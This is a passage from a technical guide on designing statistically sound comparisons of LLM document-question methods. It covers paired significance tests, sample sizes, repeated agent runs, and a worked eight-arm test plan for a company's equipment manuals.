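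When the arms disagree on only a few questions, an exact version of McNemar's test is safer. For example, Hamilton and colleagues compared mini with nano on whole-corpus prompting. The ordinary test gave p = 0.0495, just under the usual 0.05 limit, but the exact test gave 0.078. These values imply that mini alone was right on 15 questions and nano alone on 6. The exact test calculates how often 21 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that standard formulas give inadequate confidence intervals for small tests.

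### How many questions a test needs

The number of questions depends on the gap to detect, δ, and the share of questions on which the arms disagree, D:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference between equally good arms, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ. The square of their sum is 7.84, so if the arms' scores differ on 20% of questions, detecting a five-point gap takes 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.0025, or about 630 questions.

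*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) rearranges this formula to find the smallest gap that a test of a given size can reliably detect. The table shows the results of the same calculation with 20% disagreement.

| Questions | Gap detected 80% of the time | A test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 20 points | Banerjee and colleagues, answerable questions on eleven papers |
| 50 | 18 points | Banerjee and colleagues, news articles |
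| 162 | 10 points | Hamilton and colleagues, each model |
| 200 | 9 points | Cao and colleagues, each benchmark |
| 630 | 5 points | |
| 1,000 | 4 points | |

With 38 questions and 20% disagreement, the arms differ on about eight questions. Even if one arm won seven of those eight, the exact test would give p = 0.07. The gaps of 0.05 to 0.13 in the eleven-paper test are therefore too small to establish with 38 questions, though that test gave half marks, which require a slightly different calculation. Fifty questions can be enough to detect a very large gap, such as the 26-to-34-point gaps on the news articles, although the unequal document pools make those gaps hard to interpret.

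Finding no significant difference on 200 questions is weak evidence that two methods perform equally well. Codex's half-point lead over the long prompt on LongBench-v2 is also weak evidence that those two do.

Common sample-size calculators can mislead here because many assume that each arm answers different questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives an example in which two systems have accuracies of 65% and 60% and their results have a correlation of 0.30. The test needs 1,028 questions, but applying a standard adjustment for paired data to the output of three common formulas and tools gives 515.

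### Repeated runs

The same agent can succeed on a question in one run and fail in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on 500 software repairs. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. One agent that averaged 34.4% solved an estimated 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Scores on document questions may vary less because these questions usually take fewer steps than software repairs, but a small change in an agent's first query can still lead it to different documents.

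Temperature controls how randomly a model picks words. Setting it to zero didn't remove the variation, and also changed what the test measured. One agent averaged 31.4% at its normal temperature and 20.4% at zero, so a tester should use the temperature that the real system will use.

Running each question several times and averaging the results removes only part of the uncertainty. Miller gives a formula that separates the parts:

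n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / δ²

Here ω² measures how much the true difference between arms A and B varies from question to question. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each arm's result varies between runs on the same question, and K is the number of runs.

Suppose run-to-run variation accounts for half of the 0.20 in the earlier example. Three runs per question would reduce the number of questions needed from about 630 to 420, and more runs could not reduce it below about 310. Three runs of 420 questions require twice as many answers as one run of 630, so repeated runs are worthwhile mainly when writing questions takes much more effort than generating answers. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate the two kinds of variation from repeated trials.

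Running 162 questions five times gives 810 answers but only 162 independent cases. One way to get a valid interval for the gap between methods is to draw 162 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, and keep all the answers to each question together. The tester recalculates the gap for each draw, repeats the draw several thousand times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

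### A test for the 60 manuals

The bottling company wants to choose a method for its 60 manuals. It collects 630 questions that the manuals answer and 100 that they don't, ideally from technicians and in the proportions that technicians ask them. It uses another 100 questions only to choose settings. The questions cover as many manuals as possible, and someone finds the gold evidence for each answerable question in the converted text.

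At 15 minutes each, 830 questions take about 200 hours to prepare. If only a gap of ten points or more would change the company's decision, about 160 answerable questions are enough.

The test has eight arms. The scores are invented and cover the answerable questions.

| Arm | What the model can read | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Only the question | 12% |
| Oracle | The gold evidence | 93% |
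| Whole corpus | All 60 manuals, 600,000 tokens | 85% |
| One-pass, k = 5 | 2,000 tokens | 66% |
| One-pass, k = 20 | 8,000 tokens | 76% |
| One-pass, k = 80 | 32,000 tokens | 80% |
| Agent with index | Five chunks from each search | 86% |
| Agent with files | Text found with grep, find and read | 82% |

Every arm uses the same model version, temperature and reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra would work, since its context window can hold all 60 manuals. The company converts the manuals to text once and uses that text throughout. The one-pass arms and the first agent also share the same index, chunks, ranking method and reranker.

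Using the same chunks for every system matters because chunk boundaries can affect scores. When Pulivarthi and colleagues changed the model that built tables of contents for their documents, the chunk boundaries moved too. Only one system used the tables, but the other systems' scores changed by up to 4.7 points.

In every arm, the model must put its answer alone on the last line, with the unit. If the text it can read doesn't contain the answer, it must write "not found", except in the closed-book arm, where it should guess. Software can then count refusals and check most numbers, including conversions such as 45 newton-metres to 33 pound-feet. The LLM judge marks the rest. The company reports correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

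Each method gets the same number of trials, perhaps ten, on the 100 tuning questions. The company can vary the wording and order of the manuals for whole-corpus prompting, chunk sizes and rerankers for one-pass retrieval, and tool descriptions and call limits for the agents. It fixes every setting before running the test questions. Pulivarthi and colleagues similarly used separate questions to choose the size of their agent's outlines.

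For each answer, the company logs:

- the exact text that reached the model, after any cuts by the harness
- every search, file command and model call
- input, cached, output and reasoning tokens, with the cost and time
- whether an agent stopped by itself or reached a limit

Comparing the logged text with the gold evidence gives each arm's coverage. The comparison has to allow for facts that appear in more than one place. Pulivarthi and colleagues left their largest collection out of this analysis because several pages could contain the right evidence but the answer key listed only one.

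At the prices given earlier, input for 730 questions would cost about $8,760 in the whole-corpus arm without caching, or about $890 if the manuals stayed cached throughout. One-pass retrieval with five chunks would cost about $15. The company should report both the cached and uncached costs.

### What each difference measures

| Difference | Gap in the example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle minus closed-book | 81 | How far the test depends on the documents |
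| Oracle minus whole corpus | 8 | Accuracy lost when the evidence is among 600,000 tokens |
| One-pass, k = 80 minus k = 5 | 14 | The gain from retrieving more text |
| Whole corpus minus one-pass, k = 80 | 5 | The gain from supplying everything instead of one large search |
| Agent with index minus one-pass, k = 20 | 10 | The gain from searching again |
| Agent with index minus agent with files | 4 | The effect of the search tools |
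| Agent with index minus whole corpus | 1 | The gain from searching instead of supplying everything |

The fifth comparison assumes that the agent received about 20 chunks per question, as counted from the logs. Comparing the agent with one-pass retrieval at k = 5 would give a 20-point gap, but part of that gap would come from the agent reading more text. If whole-corpus prompting beats the oracle arm, the gold evidence is probably incomplete.

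With 630 questions and 20% disagreement, each gap has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The agent's one-point lead over whole-corpus prompting is therefore too small to show which is more accurate, and the company can choose between them on cost and speed. The margin is wider for a single type of question. If the 630 questions are split equally among lookup, multi-fact, comparison and aggregation, each type has about 158, which is enough to detect a ten-point gap but not a five-point one.

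Testing all seven differences at the 5% level would give up to a 30% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent. The company should name its main comparison in advance and use the others to explain the result. Here the main comparison is the agent with the index against whole-corpus prompting. Two main comparisons, each tested at the 2.5% level, would need about 760 questions.

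### When the collection doesn't fit

Suppose the company's collection grows to 6,000 manuals, or 60 million tokens. The company can still compare one-pass retrieval and the agents on the full collection, but whole-corpus prompting is no longer possible, and giving that method only a sample of the manuals would make the document pools unequal.

Instead, the company can choose a fixed set of 60 manuals, including some that are easy to confuse, and run every arm on it with questions about those manuals. It then reruns the retrieval and agent arms on all 6,000 manuals with the same questions. The first run compares the methods fairly on a small collection, and the second shows how much accuracy each search method loses as the collection grows. Repeating the test with several different sets of 60 would show whether the result depends on the manuals chosen.

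The company may also be able to narrow the collection in real use. Hamilton and colleagues suggest identifying the machine, then loading only its manuals. This is a separate method and needs its own arm. The step that picks the manuals must use only the technician's question, and if it leaves out the P-40 manual on the torque question, the omission should count against the method.
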